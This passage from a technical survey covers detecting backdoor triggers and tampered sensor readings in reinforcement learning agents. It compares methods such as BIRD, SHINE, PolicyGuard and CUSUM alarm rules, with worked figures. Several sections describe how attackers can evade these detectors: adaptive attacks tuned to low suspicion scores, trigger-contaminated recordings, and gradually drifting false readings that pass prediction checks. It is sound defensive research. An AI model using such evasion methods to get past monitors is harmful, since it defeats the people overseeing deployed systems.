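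Most warning signs inside the network are unreliable for detecting planted triggers. The trigger was in the training data, and the attacker rewarded a firm response to it, so it may not produce the high entropy or conflicting value estimates that are meant to reveal unfamiliar observations. The curvature test is meant to detect traces of a search for the smallest harmful change, but the attacker does no such search at run time. Some defenders can't see these signals at all, because they bought a finished policy and can only send it observations and receive actions.

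### Reconstructing the trigger

Some methods try to work out what the trigger looks like. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, start from the policy's value network. It learned from the attacker's rewards, so it tends to give high values to observations that contain the trigger. BIRD searches for a small, compact patch $\Delta$ that raises these values on ordinary screens. It then adds the patch to every screen of a clean game and measures the change in the true reward:

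$$\varphi(\pi,\Delta)=\frac{\bar\eta(\pi,\Delta)-\bar\eta(\pi)}{\eta_{\max}}$$

Here $\bar\eta(\pi)$ is the average total reward without the patch, $\bar\eta(\pi,\Delta)$ is the average with it, and $\eta_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference. If a Pong agent's score falls from 20 to −19, out of a range of 42 points, $\varphi$ is −39/42 ≈ −0.93. BIRD flags any policy whose $\varphi$ is at or below −0.9. The patch should leave a clean policy's reward about the same or raise it.

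Chen and colleagues tested BIRD on five backdoored and five clean policies per task. Its F1 score was 1.0 in Space Invaders and 0.909 in Qbert, but only 0.667 in one two-player game, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies. BIRD classifies the policy as a whole, so it can help keep a backdoored policy from being deployed but can't identify which observation contains a trigger. An attacker could also supply a harmless value network with the backdoored policy, as Chen and colleagues discuss.

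*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) looks for the trigger in episodes that the agent lost, without using the value network. A model of whole episodes identifies the steps that contributed most to each defeat. SHINE then hides as many pixels as possible at those steps without changing the agent's action. The remaining pixels drove the action, and their average over many steps is the suspected trigger. Finally, SHINE retrains the agent to act properly when this pattern is on the screen.

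In Pong, SHINE reconstructed the trigger with an F1 score of 0.978 from 20 lost and 180 won episodes. In Space Invaders, retraining raised the average score in games with the trigger from 108 to 833. But SHINE can't start until the agent has lost some games, and finding the trigger took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) avoids retraining and searches for triggers with Monte Carlo planning, which samples many possible continuations of an episode.

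Reconstruction works less well when the backdoor has an unexpected form. Yu and colleagues tried a trigger that moves through the four corners of the screen in four steps. BIRD recovered 74% of the lost performance and SHINE 88%. They recovered 64% and 72%, respectively, against an attack that limits how far it changes the rewards during training. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* that neither method restored normal play in three Atari games when an attacker added the backdoor after training.

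### Reading activations and action probabilities

In 2022, Bharti and colleagues proposed cleaning the observations. Their method computes the main directions in which clean screens vary and removes everything else from each new screen, including a trigger such as a white square in the corner. Vyas and colleagues later trained a Breakout agent to respond to a missing brick. The gap looks like part of the game, although the rules never produce it in that place, and the cleaning method did not remove it. A detector that scores screens by their distance from clean ones would probably have trouble with it too.

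Vyas and colleagues expected the network's response to be easier to recognise than the trigger. They tested this on an agent that crosses a small grid containing lava to reach a goal. The backdoored agent walks into the lava when the lava squares form a cross. The detector learns the usual range of each neuron's activation from 10,000 episodes without triggers, leaving out the top and bottom 2%. It flags an episode if too many activations fall outside these ranges.

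The detector caught 92% of the episodes with triggers and flagged 3% of the clean ones. These figures come from the best of nine percentile settings, each tried with 80 alarm thresholds. As with AD³, choosing settings this way requires examples of attacks. The detector also needs access to the network's activations.

BehaviorGuard, the detector that Yu and colleagues developed, needs only the action probabilities. It compares the probability $p_{t,k}$ of action $k$ at step $t$ with that action's mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in clean runs:

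$$\mathrm{BDS}_t=\frac12\sum_{k}\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Suppose an agent has two actions with average probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The score is 0.25 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and 7.56 when they are 0.05 and 0.95. Unlike entropy, this score depends on which action gets the high probability. BehaviorGuard combines the average score of a run with the share of steps with rare scores. On four Atari games, it separated clean from backdoored policies with an AUROC above 0.90.

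After five suspicious steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing about half of the agent's actions. It substitutes the most common action at that point in the clean runs, whatever is on the screen. In Breakout, this raised the average score in games with the trigger from 33 to 518. The method suits games that unfold similarly each time, but a lander that starts with a random push, for example, could get an engine command meant for a different position. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested attackers who train the backdoor to keep the suspicion score low.

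### PolicyGuard: scoring one step from observations and actions

The detector in *PolicyGuard*, by Junfeng Guo and Heng Huang, needs only the observations and the chosen actions, not action probabilities, activations or a value network. It scores each step as it happens.

PolicyGuard uses a neural network to combine the current observation and action with the earlier steps into a list of numbers, $h$. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction, then learns to predict the episode's final reward from these lists. The variance is small near the data used for fitting and grows with distance from that data. PolicyGuard uses this variance, not the predicted reward, as its anomaly score.

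To save computation, the model summarises the clean steps with a few hundred representative points $Z$. The variance at $h$ is

$$U(h)=k(h,h)-k_{hZ}K_{ZZ}^{-1}k_{Zh}+k_{hZ}K_{ZZ}^{-1}\,\Sigma\,K_{ZZ}^{-1}k_{Zh}$$

where $k(h,h')=\exp(-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2\gamma^2)$ measures similarity and equals 1 for identical lists. The vector $k_{hZ}$ holds the similarities between $h$ and the representative points, $K_{ZZ}$ holds those among the points, and $\Sigma$ is the uncertainty that remains at the points themselves. With a single point, $\Sigma=0.02$ and $\gamma=1$, the formula reduces to $1-0.98\,k^2$. A clean step at a distance of 0.1 from the point scores 0.03, and a triggered step at a distance of 2 scores 0.98.

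Guo and Huang prove that triggered steps score higher on average, but their proof assumes that these steps lie farther from the representative points than clean steps do. Whether this assumption holds depends on the network that computes $h$, so it can only be tested experimentally.

The model also compares whole episodes with each other, so PolicyGuard completes an episode that is still running. It keeps the real steps up to the current one and appends the remaining steps of a clean recording. It does this with many recordings, computes the variance of the current step each time, and averages the middle half of the results. If eight continuations give variances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.60, the score is 0.04, while the ordinary mean would be 0.11. Detection was best with more than 64 continuations.

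To fit the model, Guo and Huang collected 20,000 clean episodes of up to 200 steps each, or at most 4 million steps in total. PEDM, which doesn't process game screens, trained on 45 episodes.

### Results on Atari games

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, with a patch of random pixels as the trigger. An Atari agent usually loses only after at least seven harmful actions in a row, so they scored only the first four steps after the trigger appeared, when an alarm could still prevent the loss.

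They also built a second kind of backdoor, in which the policy is clean and separate code takes control when the trigger appears. The table gives the average AUROC over the three games. STRIP, SCALE-UP and Neural Cleanse come from image classification. STRIP blends the input with other images and checks whether the decision stays suspiciously stable. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and makes the same check, and Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger.

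| Method | Backdoor in the policy network | Backdoor in separate code |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | 0.476 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 |
| Neural Cleanse (a variant without network access in the last column) | 0.714 | 0.500 |

The three image methods drop to about chance level when the harmful behaviour sits in separate code. Blending or rescaling the screen probably changes the trigger too much for the code to detect it, and Neural Cleanse finds no trace of the trigger in the policy's responses. PolicyGuard and SHINE examine what the agent did in each situation, so they depend little on which program chose the action. The comparison may be unfair to SHINE, because it needs lost games to find the trigger and Guo and Huang gave none of the methods access to triggered episodes.

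PolicyGuard makes many errors despite its AUROC. Against a newer attack, it caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, while wrongly flagging about 10% of clean steps. At that rate, a clean episode of 200 steps would average about 20 false alarms.

PolicyGuard's performance also dropped sharply when Guo and Huang added random noise above magnitude 0.2 to the observations. Strong noise can make clean steps look unfamiliar too, so the detector would suit a robot with poor sensors less well than a video game. All the Atari triggers were pixel patches, so it is unclear how well PolicyGuard would detect a trigger such as a missing brick. The agent's unusual action might reveal the trigger even if the screen looked normal.

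### Attackers who know about PolicyGuard

Guo and Huang ran their main test of adaptive attackers in a pair of two-player games, where the trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent. The attacker made the harmful actions more like the agent's normal ones until they scored about 0.035, the same as clean steps, and then trained the backdoor. The agent did not learn the backdoor when 40% or less of the training data contained the trigger. When more of the data contained it, the backdoor worked, but the agent played worse without the trigger, and the scores of triggered steps rose well above normal.

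In a smaller test on Breakout, the attacker designed a patch to minimise PolicyGuard's score, but the AUROC fell only from 0.869 to 0.837. Guo and Huang refitted the detector after the attacker had designed the patch, so the attacker never optimised against the final detector. They suggest this is one reason the attack failed. An attacker with a copy of it might do better.

### If the recordings contain the trigger

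PolicyGuard, BehaviorGuard and the activation detector all learn what is normal from recordings assumed to contain no trigger. Yuan and colleagues argue that defenders often can't guarantee this. Testing a driving policy without triggers, for example, requires a simulator of roads and traffic. Few users could build one, and once a specialist company releases one, attackers can use it too. SHINE therefore works in an environment that may contain triggers. It restored the Breakout agent's play even when every screen it worked from contained the trigger, but the repaired agent scored 20.4 in clean games, compared with 25.4 when some of those screens had been clean.

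Contaminated recordings would affect PolicyGuard more directly. Guo and Huang cite a theorem that the variance at a step shrinks towards zero as the number of similar recorded steps grows. Clean steps get low scores for this reason, and triggered steps would too if the recordings contained enough of them. In the single-point example, if the trigger appeared so often that the model placed a second representative point on it, the triggered step's score would fall from 0.98 to 0.02, below the clean step's 0.03.

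A few triggered steps would probably do little harm, because the model represents up to 4 million steps with only a few hundred points. But a trigger present in 1% of 4 million steps would supply 40,000 examples. Guo and Huang fitted the model only on clean recordings, so their results don't show how much contamination it can tolerate. The activation detector's limit is easier to estimate. If the trigger raises a neuron's activation and is present in more than 2% of the recorded steps, the neuron's normal range expands to include triggered values.

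Designers could discard every low-scoring episode before fitting a detector. This would remove episodes in which the trigger made the agent lose, but not those in which the trigger appeared too briefly to affect the result.

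## From scores to alarms, and how the detectors compare

The simplest way to turn scores into alarms is to compare each score with a fixed threshold, ignoring earlier scores. Statisticians call this rule a Shewhart chart. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that it gives the best chance of catching a change at the step where it occurs. It works less well for small changes, because several slightly raised scores in a row can be strong evidence even if none is remarkable alone.

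### Adding up weak evidence

A moving average combines recent scores, so a single odd one matters less. If the scores are independent, averaging 25 of them cuts the random variation to a fifth. The monitor for a two-armed robot in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) averages over 50 steps and gives the latest scores the most weight. Designers have to choose the window length in advance. A longer window smooths out more noise but delays the response to a sudden change.

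The cumulative sum rule (CUSUM), which dates from 1954, has no window. It keeps a running total $W_t$ that starts at 0 and changes with each score $s_t$:

$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+s_t-m-k)$$

Here $m$ is the average clean score, and $k$, the slack, is a small allowance that pulls the total back down while nothing is wrong. The total can't fall below 0, so a long clean period can't push it low enough to hide a later change. The alarm sounds when $W_t$ reaches a threshold.

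In this made-up run, the average clean score is 2, the slack is 0.5 and tampering begins at step 4. Each step therefore adds the score minus 2.5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Score | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Average of last three scores | – | – | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

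A fixed threshold of 4 misses the tampering. Lowering it to 3.1 catches step 4 but also flags step 2, which was clean. A threshold of 3 on the moving average and a threshold of 2 on the cumulative sum both raise an alarm at step 6, with no false alarms. If the tampered scores settle at 2.9, the moving average never reaches 3, but the cumulative sum grows by 0.4 per step and reaches 2 after five steps.

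The amount that CUSUM adds at each step has a statistical meaning. Suppose that scores follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and that tampering raises their mean from 2 to 3. The logarithm of how much more likely a score $s$ is under tampering than under normal operation is then exactly $s-2.5$. Xie and colleagues set out the theory for this version of the rule, assuming that the scores are independent. If the designers accept one false alarm every $1/\alpha$ steps on average, no rule can have a typical delay much shorter than

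$$\frac{\lvert\ln\alpha\rvert}{D}$$

when $\alpha$ is small, and CUSUM comes close to this limit. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tampered and clean scores, which is 0.5 in this example. For one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the delay comes to about 18 steps. A fixed threshold with the same false alarm rate would need about 300, because only one tampered score in 300 would exceed it. For a jump of four standard deviations the fixed threshold does fine, with an alarm within two steps on average.

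$D$ is proportional to the square of the change in the mean score. If tampering raises the mean by only 0.1, the delay grows a hundredfold to about 1,800 steps, more than three times the length of a 500-step flight.

### Quick alarms cost false alarms

A lower threshold shortens the detection delay but causes more false alarms. In an example by Xie and colleagues, the mean of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the change 60 steps later. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner, but it also gives a false alarm at step 112.

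False alarms add up quickly over an episode. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% per step raises an average of five false alarms in a clean 500-step flight. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one is $1-0.99^{500}$, or more than 99%. Neighbouring scores are usually correlated, so false alarms tend to cluster. If they came in runs of ten, the average would still be five, but only about 39% of clean flights would contain any.

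If steps are independent, limiting false alarms to 1% of flights requires a false-alarm rate of about one in 50,000 per step. The thirty clean flights that Mittag and colleagues used for fitting are far too few to set a threshold for that rate.

Danesh and Fern used CUSUM to turn the errors of their recurrent predictor into alarms. On the lander, the average delay was about 5 steps for sensor faults and 7 for changes to the environment. But the alarm sounded on 7% to 8% of clean steps, or 35 to 40 times in a clean 500-step flight, so the short delays are weak evidence of how quickly a usable detector would respond.

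Nasvytis and colleagues instead controlled the false-alarm rate per episode. They ran CUSUM on separate clean episodes, recorded the highest total in each, and set the threshold so that about 1% of these episodes would exceed it. In the simplest test, the rule detected a switch from uncorrelated to correlated noise after 20 to 28 steps on average with DEXTER's scores, but never detected it with PEDM's. Under severe mechanical disturbances in CartPole, it raised an alarm within three steps with PEDM's scores but took 50 or more with DEXTER's.

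The published pseudocode lets the total fall below 0 during calibration but not during detection, which probably makes the true false alarm rate higher than 1%. For example, if three clean scores differ from the average by −3, −2 and +4, the calibration total never rises above 0, but the detection total ends at 4. The rule also has no slack, so nothing pulls the total down during a long clean episode.

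### Thresholds for whole episodes

Because clean scores often rise late in an episode, a fixed threshold may be too high for the early steps or too low for the late ones. *Foresight* (2026), which monitors robots during long manipulation tasks, uses a threshold that changes with time:

$$\delta_t=\mu_t+\hat q\,\sigma_t$$

At step $t$, $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs and $\sigma_t$ is their usual spread around that average. The designers take the largest value of $(s_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t$ in each run of a separate calibration set, then choose $\hat q$ so that only a small share $\alpha$ of these values exceed it. Suppose clean scores average 1 early in a flight and 3 near the ground, with a spread of 0.5 throughout, and $\hat q$ is 4. The threshold then rises from 3 to 5. An early score of 4 would set off the alarm, but a fixed threshold of 5 would miss it.

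The calibration uses only the largest deviation from each run, so correlation between neighbouring steps no longer matters. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses the same approach and states the resulting guarantee that at most a share $\alpha$ of new successful runs will have a false alarm, provided that they are interchangeable with the calibration runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also tests setting the threshold separately at each step, which was more sensitive but gave more false alarms.

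Such guarantees need many clean runs. A new clean run has a 1 in 31 chance of deviating more than all 30 calibration runs, so 30 runs can't guarantee a false alarm rate below about 3%. Guaranteeing at most one false alarm per 1,000 runs takes 999 calibration runs. The calibration runs must also stay interchangeable with new ones, and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* warns that wear, sensor drift and changes in how people operate a robot can break this condition after deployment.

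### When attacks are rare

Even a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. If a share $p$ of flights is attacked, the detector catches a share $d$ of those attacks, and a share $f$ of clean flights has a false alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose that an attacker tampers with one flight in 1,000 and that 1% of clean flights trigger a false alarm. Even if the detector catches every attack, only 9% of its alarms are real. If it catches 70% of attacks, 6.5% are real. Reducing false alarms to one clean flight in 1,000 would help far more than improving the catch rate, because 50% of alarms would then be real for a detector that catches every attack.

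Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this calculation for a small computer network that logs a million records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 1,000 records, about 2% of alarms would be real. With one false alarm per 100,000, about 66% would be real. He expected security staff to learn to ignore alarms that were usually false.

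Ordinary faults further lower the share of alarms that come from attacks, because most detectors react to faults too. If one flight in 100 has a bad sensor that also sets off the alarm, the 9% in the lander example falls to about 5%. The operator would still want to know about the bad sensor, but would have little reason to suspect an attack.

### Eight detectors and nine faults on one lander

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues published in July 2026, applies eight detectors to the same lander and policy. The team ran twenty flights for each of nine faults, and every fault began at step 166 of up to 500. They added five faults to finished recordings and introduced the other four during flight, because faults such as a stuck engine change where the lander goes.

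The table averages each detector's results over the nine faults. The third column gives the share of clean steps that the detector would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. The last column gives the delay at the threshold the detector actually used, which is recorded as 334 steps if no alarm came before the end.

| Detector | AUROC | Clean steps flagged at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
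|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

The time-series detector summarises a window of recent steps with statistics such as the mean, slope and range, and measures how unusual those statistics are. It resembles DEXTER, which computes 794 statistics per reading. *DEEDEE* uses only two, the average of the window and the similarity of the latest value to the earlier ones. Its reported accuracy is about five percentage points higher than strong earlier detectors achieved. Ensemble disagreement here means the spread of several networks' predictions of the next observation.

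CUSUM did no better than guessing, but it was tested as a detector of its own, not as an alarm rule for PEDM or another strong detector, so the result doesn't show that adding up scores is useless. CUSUM accumulates whatever number it receives, so if that number also rises late in clean flights, the total grows whether or not there is a fault.

The averages hide large differences between faults:

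| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Its delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Some readings set to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| All readings shifted and more variable | Kernel density estimate | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Readings up to ten steps late | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
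| Engine repeats an old action (live) | Kernel density estimate | 0.919 | 45 |
| Every movement enlarged (live) | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements gradually enlarged (live) | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Movements enlarged only when the policy calls for the main engine (live) | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

For this lander, at the strength tested, detection is almost solved for four of the five faults that alter only the observations. The exception is delay, where PEDM would have to flag 85% of clean steps to catch 95% of delayed ones.

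The kernel density estimate detects the stuck engine indirectly, from the unusual positions and speeds that the craft reaches after the wrong action has been repeated for a while. It doesn't use actions, and the recorded actions are the ones the policy chose, not the ones the engine carried out. An operator would therefore learn that the flight had gone wrong, but not that an engine had caused it.

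The result for the fault tied to the main engine, 0.636, may make PEDM look worse than it is. The fault changes the movement only at steps when the policy calls for that engine, yet the benchmark labels every step after step 166 as faulty. Suppose the policy fires the main engine on 30% of those steps and the rest look normal. A detector that perfectly identified the altered movements would then score only 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65. The paper doesn't report how often the engine fired, so it is unclear how close 0.636 is to the best possible score. PEDM's alarm threshold was still too high to be useful here, since PEDM raised no alarm in any of the twenty flights.

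Detection also depends on the strength of the fault. PEDM scored 0.927, the value in the table, when each movement of the lander was 2.2 times its normal size. It scored 0.826 at 1.6 times and only 0.608 at 1.15 times. Testing different strengths could therefore change how hard each fault appears to detect, and perhaps how the detectors rank.

### Comparing the same moments of a flight

Suppose a detector gives scores of 1 and 2 early in a clean flight and 5 and 6 near the end. In another flight, a fault begins halfway, and the late scores are again 5 and 6. The detector hasn't reacted to the fault, but comparing the late, faulty steps with the early, clean ones gives a perfect AUROC of 1. Comparing the faulty steps with the late steps of the clean flight gives 0.5.

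Mittag and colleagues avoided this by comparing each faulty flight with the same moments of a matching clean flight, which they call a matched-time comparison. The change affected the Lyapunov detector most. This detector finds the stretch of clean data most similar to the current one and measures how quickly the two diverge. Its AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, while PEDM's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

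A control test confirms the explanation. The team took flights without faults, labelled the steps from 166 onwards as faulty, and recalculated the AUROC. The Lyapunov detector reached 0.812, although there was nothing to detect. The kernel density estimate got 0.376, which means its scores tended to fall late in a clean flight, so a comparison with early steps would have underrated it.

Matching each faulty flight with a clean twin also has limits. When a fault acts during the flight, the faulty craft soon leaves its twin's path, so the comparison also measures the fault's later effects. An operator also has no clean twin of the current flight. A threshold that changes with time, like the one in *Foresight*, is the nearest practical substitute, but it compares the flight with an average of earlier flights that started differently.

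### Good rankings and late alarms

PEDM and the time-series detector have similar AUROCs, but PEDM is much slower to raise an alarm. For the enlarged movements, PEDM has the higher AUROC (0.927 against 0.899), but it takes 297 steps to raise an alarm, while the time-series detector takes 27. A lander would often have crashed or landed before PEDM raised its alarm.

The cause is PEDM's threshold, which is the highest clean score. Most of the other detectors use a high percentile instead, which is easier to exceed. The delays were therefore measured at different false alarm rates, and part of the time-series detector's lead may come from its looser threshold. A fairer test would set each detector's threshold to produce the same rate of false alarms per clean flight and then compare delays.

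A short delay isn't always a good sign either. For the fault tied to the main engine, CUSUM had the shortest delay of all, 146 steps, but its AUROC was only 0.470. Its scores were slightly higher in the clean flights than in the faulty ones, so the alarms had little to do with the fault.

Nasvytis and colleagues had found a similar gap with Reacher, the simulated robot arm. PEDM's AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.99 for four severe disturbances. But with CUSUM as the alarm rule, the average detection time for three of them was over 190 steps, close to the full length of an episode. This may be because a few clean episodes with unusually large totals pushed the threshold up. If so, improving the scores wouldn't fix the delay, but choosing the threshold differently might.

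### From three environments in 2021 to one in 2026

The 2021 benchmark by Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro included the video game Pong, with noise and blur on the screens, as well as the altered versions of CartPole and Pendulum. It compared ensembles against dropout and against DropConnect, which switches off individual connections in a network instead of whole units. Ensembles were the best detectors overall.

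Danesh and Fern published a larger set in the same year, with seven environments and 1,000 faulty episodes per fault in each. They avoided faults that would make the agent fail at once, because a crash is easy to detect and the alarm should come before it. On the lander, the average reward fell from 214 to between 81 and 186, depending on the fault. The policy also received the altered readings and acted on them.

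In OOD-RL-Bench, the policy never acted on the altered readings. The benchmark has better controls than its predecessors and reports delays as well as AUROC, but all its numbers come from one policy in one environment with eight readings. Mittag and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with images, more readings or hidden variables need separate tests.

All these benchmarks apply a fixed list of faults at set strengths, without regard to the detector. This is reasonable for equipment failures, because a worn sensor doesn't adapt, but an attacker can choose the fault, its strength and its timing. An attacker who had read the OOD-RL-Bench results would have little reason to add random noise, which the best detector catches at once, and could delay the readings instead. The benchmark's average over nine faults gives noise and delay the same weight.

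## What the detector must be able to see

The detectors described so far need very different data, and an operator who can't supply a detector's inputs can't use it, however well it scores in tests. AD³ needs only the agent's actions, because it checks which action follows which. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) proposes Bellman Deviation Detection, which needs the complete state, the action and the reward at every step, as well as the agent's own value estimates.

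### Inputs for each kind of detector

In this table, "complete states" means every variable that affects what happens next. The last column shows whether the detector has to wait until an episode ends to raise an alarm.

| Detector | Observations | Complete states | Actions | Rewards | Network internals | Clean data | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, kernel density | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
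| MDX | yes | no | yes | no | late-layer features | mostly clean | no |
| Detect-and-denoise | yes | no | no | no | only to train the denoiser | yes | no |
| Value disagreement (UBOOD) | yes | no | yes | no | several value estimates | yes | no |
| Policy entropy (PEOC) | yes | no | no | no | action probabilities | yes | no |
| Curvature test | yes | no | no | no | gradients | for the threshold | no |
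| Action sequences (AD³) | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no, but many steps |
| One-step prediction (PEDM) | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Transition clustering | yes | preferably | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Time-series windows (DEXTER, DEEDEE) | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no, but a full window |
| PolicyGuard | yes | no | yes | only for fitting | no | yes | no |
| SHINE | yes | no | yes | wins and losses | to retrain the policy | no | yes |
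| Bellman Deviation Detection | yes | yes | yes | yes | value estimates | no | no, but a very long record |

Observations and actions are easy to give the detector because every deployed agent already handles both. However, a log of the agent's chosen actions may not match what the motors did.

Requiring clean data is realistic if the operator can record the agent when nobody could have tampered with it, for example during factory tests, and if the detector doesn't need too much data. If a robot needs two minutes per episode, recording the 45 episodes used to train PEDM would take an hour and a half, while the 20,000 used for PolicyGuard would take four weeks of continuous operation.

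Access to network internals is realistic mainly for a company that trained its own policy. Rewards are harder to obtain after deployment. An operator could calculate the lander's reward from its reported position and speed, but if those reports are false, the calculated reward will be wrong too. Detectors that need a whole episode can't prevent a crash, though they can help investigators afterward.

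Complete states are often the least realistic requirement. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, counted 40 papers that treated a partially observable task as fully observable and did nothing to compensate. Only eight acknowledged the problem. Agents trained this way can develop blind spots, according to the review.

The inputs a detector needs also depend on what it should catch. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* distinguishes states the agent rarely met in training from environments that respond differently than they did in training. A single observation may reveal an unfamiliar state, but detecting a changed response requires at least two observations and a prediction of what the second should have been.

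### When the velocity is missing

Suppose a cart rolls along a track at a constant 1 metre per second, and a sensor reports its position once per second. When the cart is at 10 metres, the next reading will be 11 if it is moving right and 9 if it is moving left. A detector that receives both position and velocity can predict which reading will come next.

If the detector sees only position, several readings can normally follow a reading of 10. If speeds in the clean data range from 2 metres per second to the left to 2 to the right, any next reading from 8 to 12 is normal, and the detector has to accept them all to avoid false alarms on ordinary journeys. An attacker can therefore report 9 when the cart is really at 11, and a controller that relies on the report will respond as if the cart were moving away from a wall it is about to hit.

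Memory recovers most of the lost precision. A detector that keeps the last two positions can work out the velocity from them and predict

$$\hat x_{t+1}=x_t+(x_t-x_{t-1})=2x_t-x_{t-1}$$

After readings of 9 and 10, the detector expects 11. This prediction is less precise than one based on a velocity sensor, because it combines the errors of two position readings. If each position reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the difference between prediction and reading has a standard deviation of $\sqrt6\approx2.4$ centimetres, compared with $\sqrt2\approx1.4$ with an exact velocity reading. An alarm threshold of three standard deviations is then 7.3 centimetres instead of 4.2, still far below 2 metres.

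But a detector that infers the velocity from the positions can't use that velocity to check them. Suppose the detector gets one reading per second, and the attacker adds 1 centimetre to the first, 2 to the second, 3 to the third, and so on. Only the first false reading disagrees with the prediction, by 1 centimetre. After that, the readings match those of a cart moving 1 centimetre per second faster, so they agree with the prediction. After 100 seconds, the reported position is wrong by a metre. An untouched velocity sensor would expose the error.

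Every further hidden variable gives the attacker more room. If an unmeasured wind can speed the cart up or slow it down, the detector must also estimate the acceleration, which takes three past positions:

$$\hat x_{t+1}=3x_t-3x_{t-1}+x_{t-2}$$

The standard deviation rises to $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ centimetres, and the threshold to 13.4 centimetres. The attacker can now add 1, 3, 6, 10 centimetres and so on, increasing the step by 1 centimetre each time. Again only the first false reading disagrees with the prediction, by 1 centimetre, but after 20 seconds the reported position is wrong by 2.1 metres. The false readings resemble the effect of a gentle wind, though a detector trained on clean data could still flag them if no such wind blew during the recordings.

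Learned detectors use the same principle with more complicated calculations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that determining a system's state may require a sequence of inputs. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes tasks in which the state, the way the environment works or the reward is hidden, and argues that networks with memory can in principle handle all three. Danesh and Fern's detector uses a recurrent predictor, which lost accuracy when they removed its memory.

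PEDM has no memory beyond the current observation and action. Haider and colleagues considered only fully observable tasks without long-term dependencies and left partial observability to future research. PEDM's strong results against severe disturbances therefore don't show how well it would do on a cart without a velocity sensor.

### Tolerance for the detector's own mistakes

Even with complete states, a detector needs some tolerance because its model is never exact. Bellman Deviation Detection makes this tolerance explicit. At each step it takes the agent's estimate $\hat Q$ of the future reward for the chosen action and compares it with the reward received plus the estimated value $\hat V$ of the next state:

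$$d=\hat Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\hat V(s')$$

It then averages $d$ separately for each state-action pair, so that random variation cancels out. With perfect estimates and true reports, each average would approach 0. If the estimates may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, an average can reach $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ even when the reports are true, and Rani and Franceschetti set the alarm threshold there.

The detector can provably guarantee both detection and no false alarms only if the attacker's false transitions change the expected value by more than $2(1+\gamma)\epsilon$. For a lander with $\gamma=0.99$ and estimates accurate to within 5 points, the detection threshold is 9.95 points and the guarantee applies only above 19.9 points. An attacker whose false readings change the value by less than that might escape detection. If a false next state has the same value and reward as the true one, the detector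 can't catch it even with perfect estimates.

The proof also assumes a finite number of states and a record long enough for each relevant combination of state and action to occur many times. The lander's readings are continuous and almost never repeat exactly, so designers would have to group similar ones, which would add another source of error.

### Complete, true and shared reports

Papers often describe a detector as having access to "the state". This may mean that the detector receives every relevant variable, that the values it receives are true, or that it receives the same reports as the agent. These are separate properties, as some possible arrangements for the lander show:

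| What the detector receives | Every variable | True values | Same reports as the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's eight readings, no wind, no tampering | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent's eight readings in an unmeasured wind | no | yes | yes |
| The agent's eight readings, with a false height | yes | no | yes |
| The simulator's own variables, while the agent gets a false height | yes | yes | no |
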